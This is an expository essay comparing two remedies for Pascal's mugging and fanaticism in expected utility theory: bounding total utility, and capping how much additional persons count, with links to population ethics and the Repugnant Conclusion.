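# Bounding total utility versus capping the number of persons that count

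## Fanatical payoffs and the two ways to limit them

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest sum. This procedure gives sensible answers for ordinary risks, but when an outcome's utility is large enough, even a minute probability of it outweighs everything else the agent cares about. Philosophers call an agent that chooses this way fanatical or reckless, and one common response is to limit how large utilities can get. The limit can apply to the utility of the whole outcome, whatever the outcome contains, or to how much utility can grow merely because the outcome contains more people.

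### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example comes from a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a chance of eternal life in heaven justifies a religious life at almost any odds. Because Pascal's reward is infinite, critics can easily reply that for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who rewards disbelief, and the infinities cancel. The stranger's number is finite, and two finite threats of the same size cancel only if their probabilities match exactly.

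The carets stand for arrows in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. Nobody could write that number out in ordinary digits, because it has far more digits than the known universe has atoms (about 10^80). Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation, so 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3). This is the number you would reach by starting with 3, building a tower of threes of that height, using the result as the height of the next tower, and repeating this for about 3^^^3 rounds.

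Yudkowsky grants that the stranger is almost certainly lying, but argues that this may not be enough to dismiss the threat. Suppose an agent assigns its initial probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. Each hypothesis then starts with a probability of about 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates it. Ten extra bits make a hypothesis roughly a thousand times less probable. But the probability depends only on the program's length, not on how long it runs or how much memory it needs, so a short program can describe an enormous world. Adding another arrow to the number of victims lengthens the program by only a few bits, which divides the probability by a modest factor but multiplies the number of victims by a vastly larger one.

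Suppose the stranger's story takes a million bits to specify, which is a generous allowance. Its probability is then about 10^-301,030. The number 3^^4, a tower of four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits. Multiplying it by that probability removes only about 301,030 of them, so the product still has about 3.6 trillion digits, and 3^^4 is itself negligible beside 3^^^3.

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, turned the observation into a theorem. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, where those probabilities never fall below some positive computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, there is a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow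 like the Busy Beaver numbers, which overtake every computable function infinitely often. The probabilities cannot shrink fast enough to offset this growth, so infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum have a size of at least 1, and the sum does not converge. The problem therefore affects the expected utility of every untested option, even when no one has made a threat.

Yudkowsky posed the case as a problem for an AI. A person dismisses the stranger, and he wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. An AI running on some bounded approximation of Solomonoff's rule would have no separate sense of absurdity to override the calculation. Its choice would depend on any small difference between the probability of 3^^^^3 deaths if it paid and the probability if it did not. One commenter replied that paying seems as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent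 them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that with so many lives at stake even a slight tendency is enough to favour paying. Yudkowsky also considered lowering the probability of hypotheses that need vast computing resources, but he doubted that such a rule could be true, because it would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which takes less computation. He left the question open. Other proposals from that period change how the victims count, for instance by counting only distinct persons or dividing a fixed weight among them.

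The case does not need a crowd of victims. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote it as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. This Pascal maximises happy days of life, with no discount for risk or delay, and counts the ten livres in the wallet as worth one such day. He puts the probability that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects 100 days in exchange for one. His mistake is to give a single probability for any promise, which lets the mugger choose a payoff large enough to outweigh it. He avoided this mistake earlier in the conversation, when he observed that a promise of 20,000 livres was much less credible than a promise of 100. De Blanc's theorem gives reason to doubt that a careful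 Pascal could always lower his probability fast enough as the promised payoff grew.

### Welfare, utility and recklessness

Bostrom's Pascal treats the goodness of his life and his utility as the same thing, but the remedies depend on distinguishing them. Welfare is a number that measures how good a life is for the person who lives it. A life that is neither good nor bad for its owner has welfare 0, and a life of welfare 1 is the unit. Utility is the number an agent assigns to an outcome, and the agent maximises its probability-weighted average. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the word causes confusion, because "utility" in "utilitarianism" often means welfare. An agent's utility can equal total welfare, but it can also rise more and more slowly as total welfare grows, and it can level off.

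Expected utility theory does not specify a utility function. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Petra Kosonen illustrates what happens when utility equals the number of lives saved. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, an expected 10 lives, so B is better, and most people can accept that. Charity Z has a probability of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 people, which is also an expected 10 lives. An agent that prefers B to A on these grounds must also prefer Z to A, although choosing Z almost certainly means letting one person die and saving no one.

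Beckstead and Thomas give the general pattern the name recklessness. A theory is reckless if, for any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for sure. "Fanaticism" is a common name for nearly the same condition. Under expected utility theory, recklessness holds exactly when utility has no upper limit. Write u for utility, set at 0 for getting nothing, and the proof takes three lines:

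1. A payoff y with probability p has expected utility p × u(y), while a payoff x for sure has u(x).
2. If u has no upper limit, then for any x and p there is a y with u(y) > u(x)/p, so p × u(y) > u(x), and the agent is reckless.
3. If u never exceeds some number B, take any good payoff x and a probability p smaller than u(x)/B. Then p × u(y) is less than u(x) for every y, and the agent is not reckless.

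Ordinary risk aversion is therefore not enough to prevent fanaticism. Suppose utility is the square root of the payoff, so that each extra life or happy day adds less than the one before. The mugger then has to offer more than x/p² instead of x/p, which is no obstacle for someone who can promise any finite amount. To rule out every such offer, the utility function has to be bounded. But a bounded function leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity: sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.

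Two other responses do not change the utility function. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that agents should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities attached to them. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* for accepting the fanatical conclusion, because every way of denying it has implications that are harder to believe.

### Bounding the total and capping the number

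The first remedy makes utility a function of total welfare and gives the function a ceiling. For n persons with total welfare W, where W is zero or more, let

U = C·W/(W + C).

The constant C is the upper limit on U, measured in lives of welfare 1. While W is small compared with C, U is almost equal to W, and the agent behaves like someone who adds up welfare. When W equals C, U is half of C, and as W grows further, U approaches C without reaching it. Any other increasing function that levels off would also block recklessness. Negative totals need a separate lower limit, which the formula does not supply.

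Let C be 10 billion, somewhat more than the number of people now alive, and count only the people whom the choice can affect. Suppose Yudkowsky's stranger has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of carrying out the threat, the same chance Pascal gave his mugger. No two outcomes can differ in utility by more than C, so averting the threat is worth at most 10^10 × 10^-16, or one millionth of a life. In an example of Wilkinson's, $2,000 spent on bednets against malaria prevents one death, so five dollars is worth more than that, about one four-hundredth of a life. The agent therefore keeps the money, and would do so even if the stranger added another arrow to the number of people threatened. But if C were much above 25 trillion lives and the probability were the same, the agent would pay.

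The second remedy puts the ceiling on the number of persons:

V = f(n) × average welfare, with f(n) = C·n/(n + C).

Here f(n) replaces a plain head count. It rises almost one for one while the population is small, reaches C/2 when n equals C, and never reaches C. The philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced principles of this kind in 1983 under the name "variable-value". *Revisiting variable-value population principles* explains that he was responding to Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", not to the mugger problem. The repugnant conclusion is that a big enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a population of excellent lives. Hurka's proposal ranks small populations roughly by total welfare and large ones roughly by average welfare.

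Write a for average welfare, so that W = n·a. The formulas become

U = C·n·a/(n·a + C) and V = C·n·a/(n + C).

Only the denominators differ, and when every life has welfare 1 they are the same. If the stranger threatens any number of people with lives of that quality, the two remedies give identical verdicts. They part when welfare per life moves away from 1:

| Persons | Welfare per life | Total welfare | U | V |
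|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | C | 0.5 C | 0.5 C |
| 99 C | 1 | 99 C | 0.99 C | 0.99 C |
| C | 99 | 99 C | 0.99 C | 49.5 C |
| C | 9,999 | 9,999 C | 0.9999 C | 4,999.5 C |
| 99 C | 0.01 | 0.99 C | 0.497 C | 0.0099 C |

The second and third rows contain the same total welfare, in one case spread over 99 times as many people. U is the same for both, but V is fifty times higher for the smaller and happier population, and it keeps rising in proportion to welfare per life, without limit. In the last row, a huge population with very poor lives still brings U to almost half its ceiling, while V stays near zero. V stays below C·a however many people are added at a fixed welfare level a, so its ceiling rises and falls with the quality of the lives.

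Recklessness is always relative to some type of payoff, and the two remedies prevent it for different types. An agent that maximises the expectation of U is not reckless about any payoff that works through total welfare. An agent that maximises the expectation of V is not reckless about the number of persons, but it is reckless about how well each of them fares if welfare per life has no upper limit. Wilkinson notes that the view that ranks populations by average welfare is reckless in the same way, because one sufficiently long and blissful life can push the average past any finite value. For a single person, f(1) is C/(1 + C), which is practically 1, so Bostrom's mugger could still persuade an agent that maximises the expectation of V to hand over its wallet. The number cap stops him only if welfare per life is also limited. If no life can have a welfare above m, V can never exceed C·m,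 so V is bounded too.

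## The case for bounding total utility

A ceiling on the utility of the whole outcome stops Bostrom's mugger as well as Yudkowsky's. Suppose utility starts at zero or above and can never exceed C. A stranger offers some payoff at probability p in return for something worth c. The payoff can raise the agent's utility by at most C, so it adds at most p·C to expected utility. If p·C is less than c, the agent refuses. This condition doesn't depend on the size or kind of payoff, so the stranger gains nothing by switching from lives to centuries of bliss.

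In Bostrom's dialogue the wallet is worth one happy day, and the mugger's story has a probability of 10^-16. If C is again 10 billion lives and a life is 30,000 happy days, then C is 3 × 10^14 days and p·C is 0.03 of a day, or about 43 minutes. Pascal therefore keeps the wallet whatever the mugger promises. His mistake of using one probability for every promise also no longer makes him give up the wallet, because he only has to be confident that the probability is below c/C.

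The economist Robert Aumann made an intuitive case for bounding utility. Without a bound, however poor the odds, there would be some prize for which a person should risk a long and happy life. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* calls this a convincing argument against unbounded utility but an ineffective one against infinite utility. An agent that assigned infinite utility to a long and happy life, and ranked nothing above it, would never risk that life for anything.

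### Limited goodness and bounded utility

A ceiling on utility can mean two things, which need different defences. It can mean that there is a limit to how good things can get. Once the world contains enough happy lives, further ones hardly improve it, so a small chance of vastly more of them is worth very little. It can also mean that goodness is unlimited but the number the agent uses to weigh gambles is capped.

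The philosopher Larry Temkin in 1993 and the economist Tyler Cowen in 1996 each proposed a limit on goodness to avoid the repugnant conclusion. *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (Cowen 2001) describes their shared idea as a scoring system. A society earns points for values such as welfare, justice and beauty, but total welfare can earn only a limited number of points. A huge population with lives barely worth living can then never make up for a large enough deficit in the other values. This is an incomplete defence against muggers, because a stranger could promise unlimited beauty unless the points for beauty are also limited.

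By 2001 Cowen no longer found the cap convincing. It implies that the value of an additional happy life eventually reaches or approaches zero, and that discovering enough people on other planets would make everyone on Earth nearly worthless. He proposed instead to limit which populations a theory has to compare, while counting every life in those populations at full value. His reason was that the repugnant conclusion works like a finite version of Pascal's wager. For any value of the unbeliever's life and any probability that God exists, some finite heaven is good enough to make belief the better bet. Similarly, in the repugnant conclusion, the quality of the poor lives is fixed first, and then the population is made large enough to "act like infinity". An agent facing a mugger can use Cowen's substitute only by giving zero probability to every population too large to be included in the comparison,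 which is a strong assumption.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a blog post from October 2025, offers a more recent defence based on introspection. It reports that improvements to an imagined utopia seem to approach an optimum, whether they add happy people or make one person happier. Someone who valued only the number of paper clips would have no such experience, because each new clip would improve the world as much as the last. One commenter found this the most persuasive part of the post, because it supports the ceiling without relying on a wish to escape the paradoxes, but wondered whether the feeling merely reflects how people get used to pleasures. Another argued that an agent close to its ceiling would care less and less about every new thing, a condition the commenter called "utility death".

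An earlier post in the series argued only that utility levels off as population grows. A reader pointed out that this would not stop a mugger who offers to make a single person unboundedly happy.

Beckstead and Thomas agree that a limit on goodness would naturally explain refusing long shots, but they doubt that there is one. They allow that there may be a limit to how much extra years can add to one person's life, but find a limit less plausible for other goods. On the ordinary utilitarian view, giving the same benefit to n people improves the world n times as much as giving it to one. Adding a concern for equality or priority for the badly off does not by itself produce a limit.

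The alternative accepts all of this and puts the ceiling elsewhere. Let f be the goodness of an outcome, zero or more and without limit, and let the agent maximise the expectation of

g = f/(f + 1).

This is the same as 1 − 1/(f + 1). When f rises, 1/(f + 1) falls, so g rises, although it never reaches 1. An outcome that is better according to f is therefore always better according to g, and an agent choosing between certain outcomes makes the same choice with either function. The repugnant conclusion survives too, if f is total welfare. (Temkin's cap avoids it because he adds the capped welfare points to points for other things.) Only choices under risk change:

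| Option | Expected f | Expected g |
|---|---|---|
| f = 9 for certain | 9 | 0.9 |
| Even chance of f = 99 or nothing | 49.5 | 0.495 |
| Even chance of f = 999 or nothing | 499.5 | 0.4995 |

An agent that maximises the expectation of f takes the gambles, while one that maximises the expectation of g takes the 9. The second agent would refuse an even chance of any larger prize, because g is always below 1 and so the expectation of g would be less than 0.5. Setting f = W/C and multiplying g by C gives the function U = C·W/(W + C).

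The ceiling on g expresses an attitude to risk. Beckstead and Thomas call it "pure" risk aversion, because it concerns risks to goodness itself. They point out that this defence depends on a disputed account of risk aversion. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the main rival to expected utility theory, a cautious agent adjusts the weight it gives to probabilities. A payoff y at probability p is then worth r(p)·u(y), where r is the agent's risk function. For any positive r(p), this value still grows without limit if u does, so this kind of caution does not prevent recklessness. Some philosophers, including John Broome, doubt that "how much better" has any clear meaning apart from choices under risk. If they are right, there is no separate f to transform, and the two ways of understanding the ceiling are nearly equivalent.

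### A gamble better than all its prizes

The remaining arguments for bounding total utility are indirect. They try to show that an agent with unbounded utility faces problems unrelated to Pascal's mugging.

Nicolaus Bernoulli described the oldest of these problems in 1713. In the modern version of his St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the player 2^n units if the first heads comes on toss n. The expected payoff is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yet the player has a three in four chance of winning no more than 4 units. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, replied that an extra unit of money is worth less to people the more they already have. This helps only if the prizes stay the same. If utility is the square root of money, a game that pays 4^n units has infinite expected utility, and Karl Menger showed in 1934 that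 large enough prizes can produce the same result for any unbounded utility function.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require bounded utility. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, the continuity axiom requires some positive probability q such that a q chance of X, and otherwise Z, is worse than Y. Let X be the St Petersburg game, Y a sure 20 units and Z nothing. Any positive chance of playing the game has an infinite expectation, so no such q exists. An agent with unbounded utility therefore violates one of the axioms that philosophers use to justify maximising expected utility. Defenders of unbounded utility can restrict the axioms to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, where unbounded utility satisfies them, but they then need another way to evaluate the St Petersburg game.

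Another common justification for maximising expected utility is that, over many gambles, average winnings will almost certainly be close to the expectation. Kosonen tests this with a story in which Satan offers humanity a biased coin every fifty years. Heads brings an enormous number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone. The chance that heads ever comes up in 20 million offers is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Maximising expected utility without a ceiling on utility means accepting every offer, which almost certainly results in a billion years of torture. Always refusing does better in nearly every possible history, so the long-run argument favours refusal in this case.

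Beckstead and Thomas show that the St Petersburg problem does not depend on expected utility theory. They assume that the agent is reckless and that "at least as good as" is transitive, and they add two principles. According to outcome-outcome dominance, if A turns out at least as well as B no matter what happens, A is at least as good as B. According to prospect-outcome dominance, if A is better than every possible outcome of B, A is better than B. The contradiction takes four steps:

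1. Start with any payoff x₀. By recklessness there is a payoff x₁ such that a ½ chance of it is better than x₀ for sure, a payoff x₂ such that a ¼ chance of it is better than x₁ for sure, and so on.
2. Let gamble A give a 1/2^n chance of xₙ for every n.
3. A always turns out at least as well as a gamble that pays xₙ in the same circumstances and nothing otherwise. So A is at least as good as a 1/2^n chance of xₙ, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for sure.
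4. This holds for every n, so A is better than each of its own possible outcomes. By prospect-outcome dominance, A is better than itself.

Bounding utility blocks the first step of the construction, because at some point no payoff is large enough. No other gamble could be better than all its own outcomes either, because expected utility is then a finite average, which cannot be higher than every number being averaged.

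A defender of unbounded utility can give up prospect-outcome dominance. That principle is trivial for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the defender can say that people wrongly extend it to infinite ones. The drawback is that someone holding a St Petersburg ticket would then want to swap it for a second, independent ticket after learning the first ticket's prize, whatever it was, despite having agreed beforehand that the tickets were equally good.

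### Agents that accept sure losses

In *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee constructed a Dutch book against an agent with unbounded utility, which is a series of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) sets out McGee's bets as follows. A fair coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the amounts won or lost are in units of utility.

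| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if first tails is on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if first tails is on toss 1 | 9 if it is on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if first tails is on toss 2 | 21 if it is on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if first tails is on toss 3 | 45 if it is on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

In each later bet, the loss is twice the previous loss plus 2, and the gain is twice the previous gain plus 3. Every bet is favourable, so the agent takes them all. But the agent ends up 1 unit poorer no matter which toss is the first to land tails. If that is toss 2, for example, the agent wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third.

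The expected total of the first N bets is always positive and rises towards 2. After N bets the agent has very probably lost 1 unit, but it has a 1/2^N chance of gaining almost 3 × 2^N. That chance adds about 3 units to the expectation however large N is, but it disappears once the agent has taken every bet. A ceiling on total utility prevents the series from continuing indefinitely. If the ceiling C is 10 billion, the thirty-second bet would have to offer a gain of about 12.9 billion, which no prize could provide.

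McGee assumes that a prize exists for every level of utility, that the agent judges each bet separately and can accept infinitely many, and that accepting a guaranteed loss is irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the last assumption for infinite sets of choices. In their counterexample, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat what she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, but if she follows that reasoning for every piece, she is expelled. The problem does not come from unbounded utility, since Eve's possible gains and losses are finite. They conclude that choosing the better option in each part of an infinite decision need not be rational, and they call a ban on unbounded utility a "craven line of retreat". They also argue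 that some people's preferences seem coherent and yet require unbounded utility. Their example is a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, provided the extra life would be long enough.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Trust in Bayes*, makes a similar reply. Suppose an agent's utility can never exceed $1. Someone offers it $0.50 today, then offers to trade that for $0.75 tomorrow, then for $0.875 the day after, and so on. Each trade is an improvement, but an agent that accepts them all never gets paid. A ceiling therefore does not prevent every trap that uses infinitely many choices. Neel Krishnaswami, who had sent Yudkowsky the paper, objected that Yudkowsky was accepting sure losses as rational. Yudkowsky answered that a ceiling would give the agent the wrong values, because the agent would sometimes turn down a vastly larger prize to avoid a slightly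 lower chance of winning.

These replies weaken McGee's argument considerably, but they do not work against a simpler case in *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020). Lin values money linearly and without limit, and she owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game and to add $100. The ride there costs only $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, because every possible prize is finite.

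Lin can lose money in a different way if she foresees her own reactions. Suppose the stranger plans to tell her what her ticket has won and then offer to trade tickets for $100. She knows she will accept, since any prize she hears will be finite. Beforehand, making that trade looks worse to her than losing $50, so she pays $50 to keep the stranger away and avoid free information, even though she could have listened and kept her ticket at no cost.

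In McGee's game the agent can always take one more bet, so every finite plan has a better one, and choosing an inferior plan is hardly a fault. Lin, by contrast, makes only two choices. She has an option that no other is sure to beat, and she ends up with one that is certain to be worse. The remaining defence is that rationality applies to each choice separately, so two reasonable choices can add up to a foolish result. Russell and Isaacs answer that anyone who says this must also give up a standard argument for the ordinary, finite rules of expected utility theory. They defend the requirement that every gamble be worth exactly as much as some possible outcome could be, but they argue that infinite utilities can meet it, and they do not conclude that all utilities must be finite.

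### Probabilities that fall too slowly

An agent can have unbounded utility and never face a gamble like Lin's if it considers large prizes improbable enough. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gave the example of a universe where each planet is worth 1 unit and the probability of exactly n planets is 2^-n. Utility has no ceiling, but its expectation is only 2, and a casino that offers trillions of planets is too unlikely to matter. The reply was that such probabilities are biased against big universes for no good reason. So whether unbounded utility causes trouble in practice depends on the probabilities an agent ought to have.

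De Blanc's 2007 theorem concerned an agent that asks a single question of an unknown environment. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended it to an agent that acts and observes over and over, and that compares whole policies. He keeps the 2007 condition on the agent's probabilities, which rules out no computable hypothesis that fits the evidence, and makes two assumptions about its utility:

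1. Utility depends only on the agent's perceptions.
2. Utility is "computably unbounded": for any number m, a program can find an opening stretch of perceptions that guarantees a utility of at least m.

Under these assumptions the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. To prove this, de Blanc takes short programs that output very large numbers. For each program, he constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then supplies perceptions worth at least that number. As in the 2007 proof, infinitely many of these environments have utilities large enough to outweigh their low probabilities. Learning from experience does not help the agent, because these environments fit all its past observations, so those observations never make them less probable.

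De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, as the planet example in effect does. It could have a utility function that no program can compute. Its utility could also depend on something other than its own perceptions. De Blanc calls the assumption that it doesn't perhaps the most questionable in the paper, since people care about their families and not just about the sight of them. The victims in Yudkowsky's story can't be seen either, so the theorem does not strictly cover an agent that cares about them. An undated draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, argues for the same conclusion but starts from a universe that runs on a Turing machine. De Blanc suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest remedy. Every policy then has a finite expected utility whatever the probabilities are, so the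 agent can always compare its options without first deciding which hypotheses to take seriously.

### A floor for threats

The ceiling handles offers, and it also handles threats to kill people who would otherwise live well, because their deaths can remove no more utility than their lives contribute. But a mugger can threaten to create people and torture them. Total welfare then falls below zero, and a ceiling doesn't limit how far utility can fall with it. De Blanc's results apply in this direction too. If utility is computably unbounded below, the expected utility of every policy is minus infinity or undefined, even if utility has a ceiling.

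A bounded utility function therefore needs a floor. The formula C·W/(W + C) does not provide one, and at W = −C it divides by zero. A simple repair is

U = C·W/(|W| + C),

which leaves positive totals as they were and keeps negative ones above −C. No two outcomes can now differ by more than 2C. With C at 10 billion and a probability of 10^-16, preventing even the worst imaginable torture is worth at most two millionths of a life, and the agent keeps its five dollars.

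The floor is harder to defend than the ceiling. Someone might believe that a world can contain so much happiness that more would hardly matter, but few people believe this about suffering. Beckstead and Thomas remark that additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. Kosonen illustrates the problem with a coin toss. The first option brings many unhappy lives on heads and a lollipop for one person on tails. The second brings far more unhappy lives on heads and lollipops for two people on tails. Suppose the first option brings 10^30 unhappy lives, each with a welfare of −1. With C at 10 billion, U on heads is then within 10^-10 of the floor, so further unhappy lives cannot lower it by more than that. If a lollipop is worth a billionth of a life, the second option has the higher expected U.

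A floor on utility also makes an agent gamble with disasters. Suppose total welfare is certain to be −9C, so U is −0.9C. The agent is then offered a gamble with a 15% chance of raising total welfare to zero and an 85% chance of making it worse. The gamble's expected utility is above −0.85C however bad the worse outcome is, so the agent accepts, even if that outcome contains a trillion times as much suffering. An agent without a floor can refuse the gamble, but it will pay any mugger who threatens enough torture.

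## The case for giving additional persons less weight

The number cap comes from a debate about how many people there should be, and whether a larger population can make up for a lower quality of life. Parfit (1986) sets out two principles that give opposite answers in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. According to the total principle, an outcome is better if it contains a greater sum of happiness, or of whatever else makes life worth living. According to the average principle, it is better if people's lives go better on average.

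The total principle leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a population of ten billion people with excellent lives. The people in Parfit's larger population never suffer, but they have only "muzak and potatoes". Their small amounts of happiness add up to the greatest total, just as the greatest mass of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles with one drop in each.

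Parfit compares this population with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that turns resources into so much happiness that utilitarians would have to give it everything. He thinks Nozick's monster is a poor objection because nobody can imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as an ordinary one. A huge crowd of people with dull lives is also a utility monster, and it is easy to imagine. Capping the number of persons that count limits the total weight given to the crowd, but not the weight given to Nozick's monster, which is a single creature.

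The average principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but gives the wrong verdict when there are few people. Sider (1991) uses an example of Parfit's to show this in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* Adam and Eve, who each have a welfare of 100, can create a hundred people with a welfare of 99. This would lower the average from 100 to about 99, so the average principle forbids it, although the new people would have splendid lives and harm nobody.

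### Hurka's compromise

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, based his compromise between these two principles on the idea that adding people is worth more when there are few than when there are many. According to Sider, Hurka supported this by comparing humans to endangered species. People go to great trouble to save the last few members of a species simply because there are so few, and perhaps humans have "diminishing marginal value" in the same way. The comparison supports him only in part, because someone who protects the last tigers may care about the survival of the species, and a similar concern for humanity would not make each early person's welfare count for more.

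In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) allow average welfare to be multiplied by any function f of population size that rises in steps that never get larger and stays below some fixed limit.

The limit can be a sharp cutoff, with f(n) = n up to C persons and f(n) = C from then on. The view then agrees exactly with the total principle below C and with the average principle above it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, give a small example in which f is 1, 2, 2.6 and 3 for one, two, three and four persons, and stays at 3 for every larger population. Four people with a welfare of 10 each have a value of 30, and so do five people or five million. If the fifth person has a welfare of 9, the value falls to 29.4, because the average drops while f stays at 3.

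The smooth version, f(n) = C·n/(n + C), has no such turning point. It gives V = C·W/(n + C), where W is total welfare. Apart from the constant factor C, this is the average welfare of the population after adding C imaginary people with a welfare of 0. When the real population is much smaller than C, the denominator is mostly imaginary people, so adding real people hardly changes it and V is close to W. When the real population is much larger than C, the imaginary people make almost no difference and V is close to C times average welfare.

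The same formula shows when an extra life is an improvement. Adding a person with welfare w, without affecting anyone else, raises V if

(W + w)/(n + 1 + C) > W/(n + C), which simplifies to w > W/(n + C).

In terms of average welfare, the newcomer's welfare has to exceed a share n/(n + C) of the average.

| Existing persons | f(n) | Value added by one more average life, as a share of its welfare | Welfare a newcomer needs, as a share of the average |
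|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 C | 0.0099 C | 98% | 1% |
| C | 0.5 C | 25% | 50% |
| 9 C | 0.9 C | 1% | 90% |
| 99 C | 0.99 C | 0.01% | 99% |

Adam and Eve may therefore have their hundred children if C is in the billions. The view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If C is 10 billion, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total value of 500 billion, while a population with a welfare of 1 per person can never reach a value of 10 billion, however large it is.

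Diminishing value alone would not achieve this. If f(n) were the square root of n, each person would add less than the one before, but 100 trillion people with a welfare of 1 would have the same total value as those ten billion excellent lives, and a larger population at that welfare would outweigh them. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* notes that principles of this type avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if f is bounded.

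### What Hudson, Ng and Sider made of it

Hurka's view implies that adding a life worth living can make the world worse, even if it affects nobody else. Hurka was prepared to accept this, but Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, was not. He argued that the compromise is open to almost all the objections that are fatal to the average principle, and to further ones of its own. Sider retells one of these objections as a story about creating a hermit, who will have a life worth living and never meet anyone. On the average principle, whether creating the hermit is right can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because they help to set the average that the hermit raises or lowers. The same is true on Hurka's principle. Hudson preferred to keep the total principle and argued that the Repugnant Conclusion is acceptable once people understand it properly.

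Ng (1989), in *What should we do about future generations?*, was looking for "Theory X", Parfit's name for a theory of population that would meet all his requirements. Ng found that no such theory exists, because two of the requirements together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. One is mere addition: adding lives worth living, without making anyone else worse off, never makes a population worse. The other says that an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average. An example shows how they combine, assuming that any two populations can be ranked:

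1. Start with 10 billion people with a welfare of 100.
2. Add 990 billion people with a welfare of 1. By mere addition, the result is no worse.
3. The average is now 1.99. Replace everyone with a trillion people who all have a welfare of 2. The new population is equal and has a higher average, so it is better.
4. The trillion people with a welfare of 2 are therefore better than the original 10 billion with a welfare of 100. Larger additions at lower levels of welfare lead to lives as close to worthless as one likes.

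The number cap rejects step 2. With C at 10 billion, the addition reduces V from 500 billion to about 20 billion. Ng's own version, Theory X′, maximises "number-dampened" total welfare. He judged that it met all of Parfit's requirements except mere addition, which it violated only in less compelling cases. But he did not adopt it. He found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and recommended the total principle for impartial comparisons, while allowing people to give some priority to their own interests.

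Sider had the narrower aim of answering Hudson, who had claimed that the hermit refutes every compromise between the two principles. Sider produced one that survives. His "geometrism" ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off, counts the first person's welfare in full, and divides each later person's welfare by successively higher powers of some number r greater than 1. If everyone has the same welfare k, the total value can never exceed k/(1 − 1/r), so geometrism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding a good life still always increases the total value. Everyone below the newcomer moves down one place, but each place then holds someone at least as well off as its previous occupant, and there is an extra place at the end.

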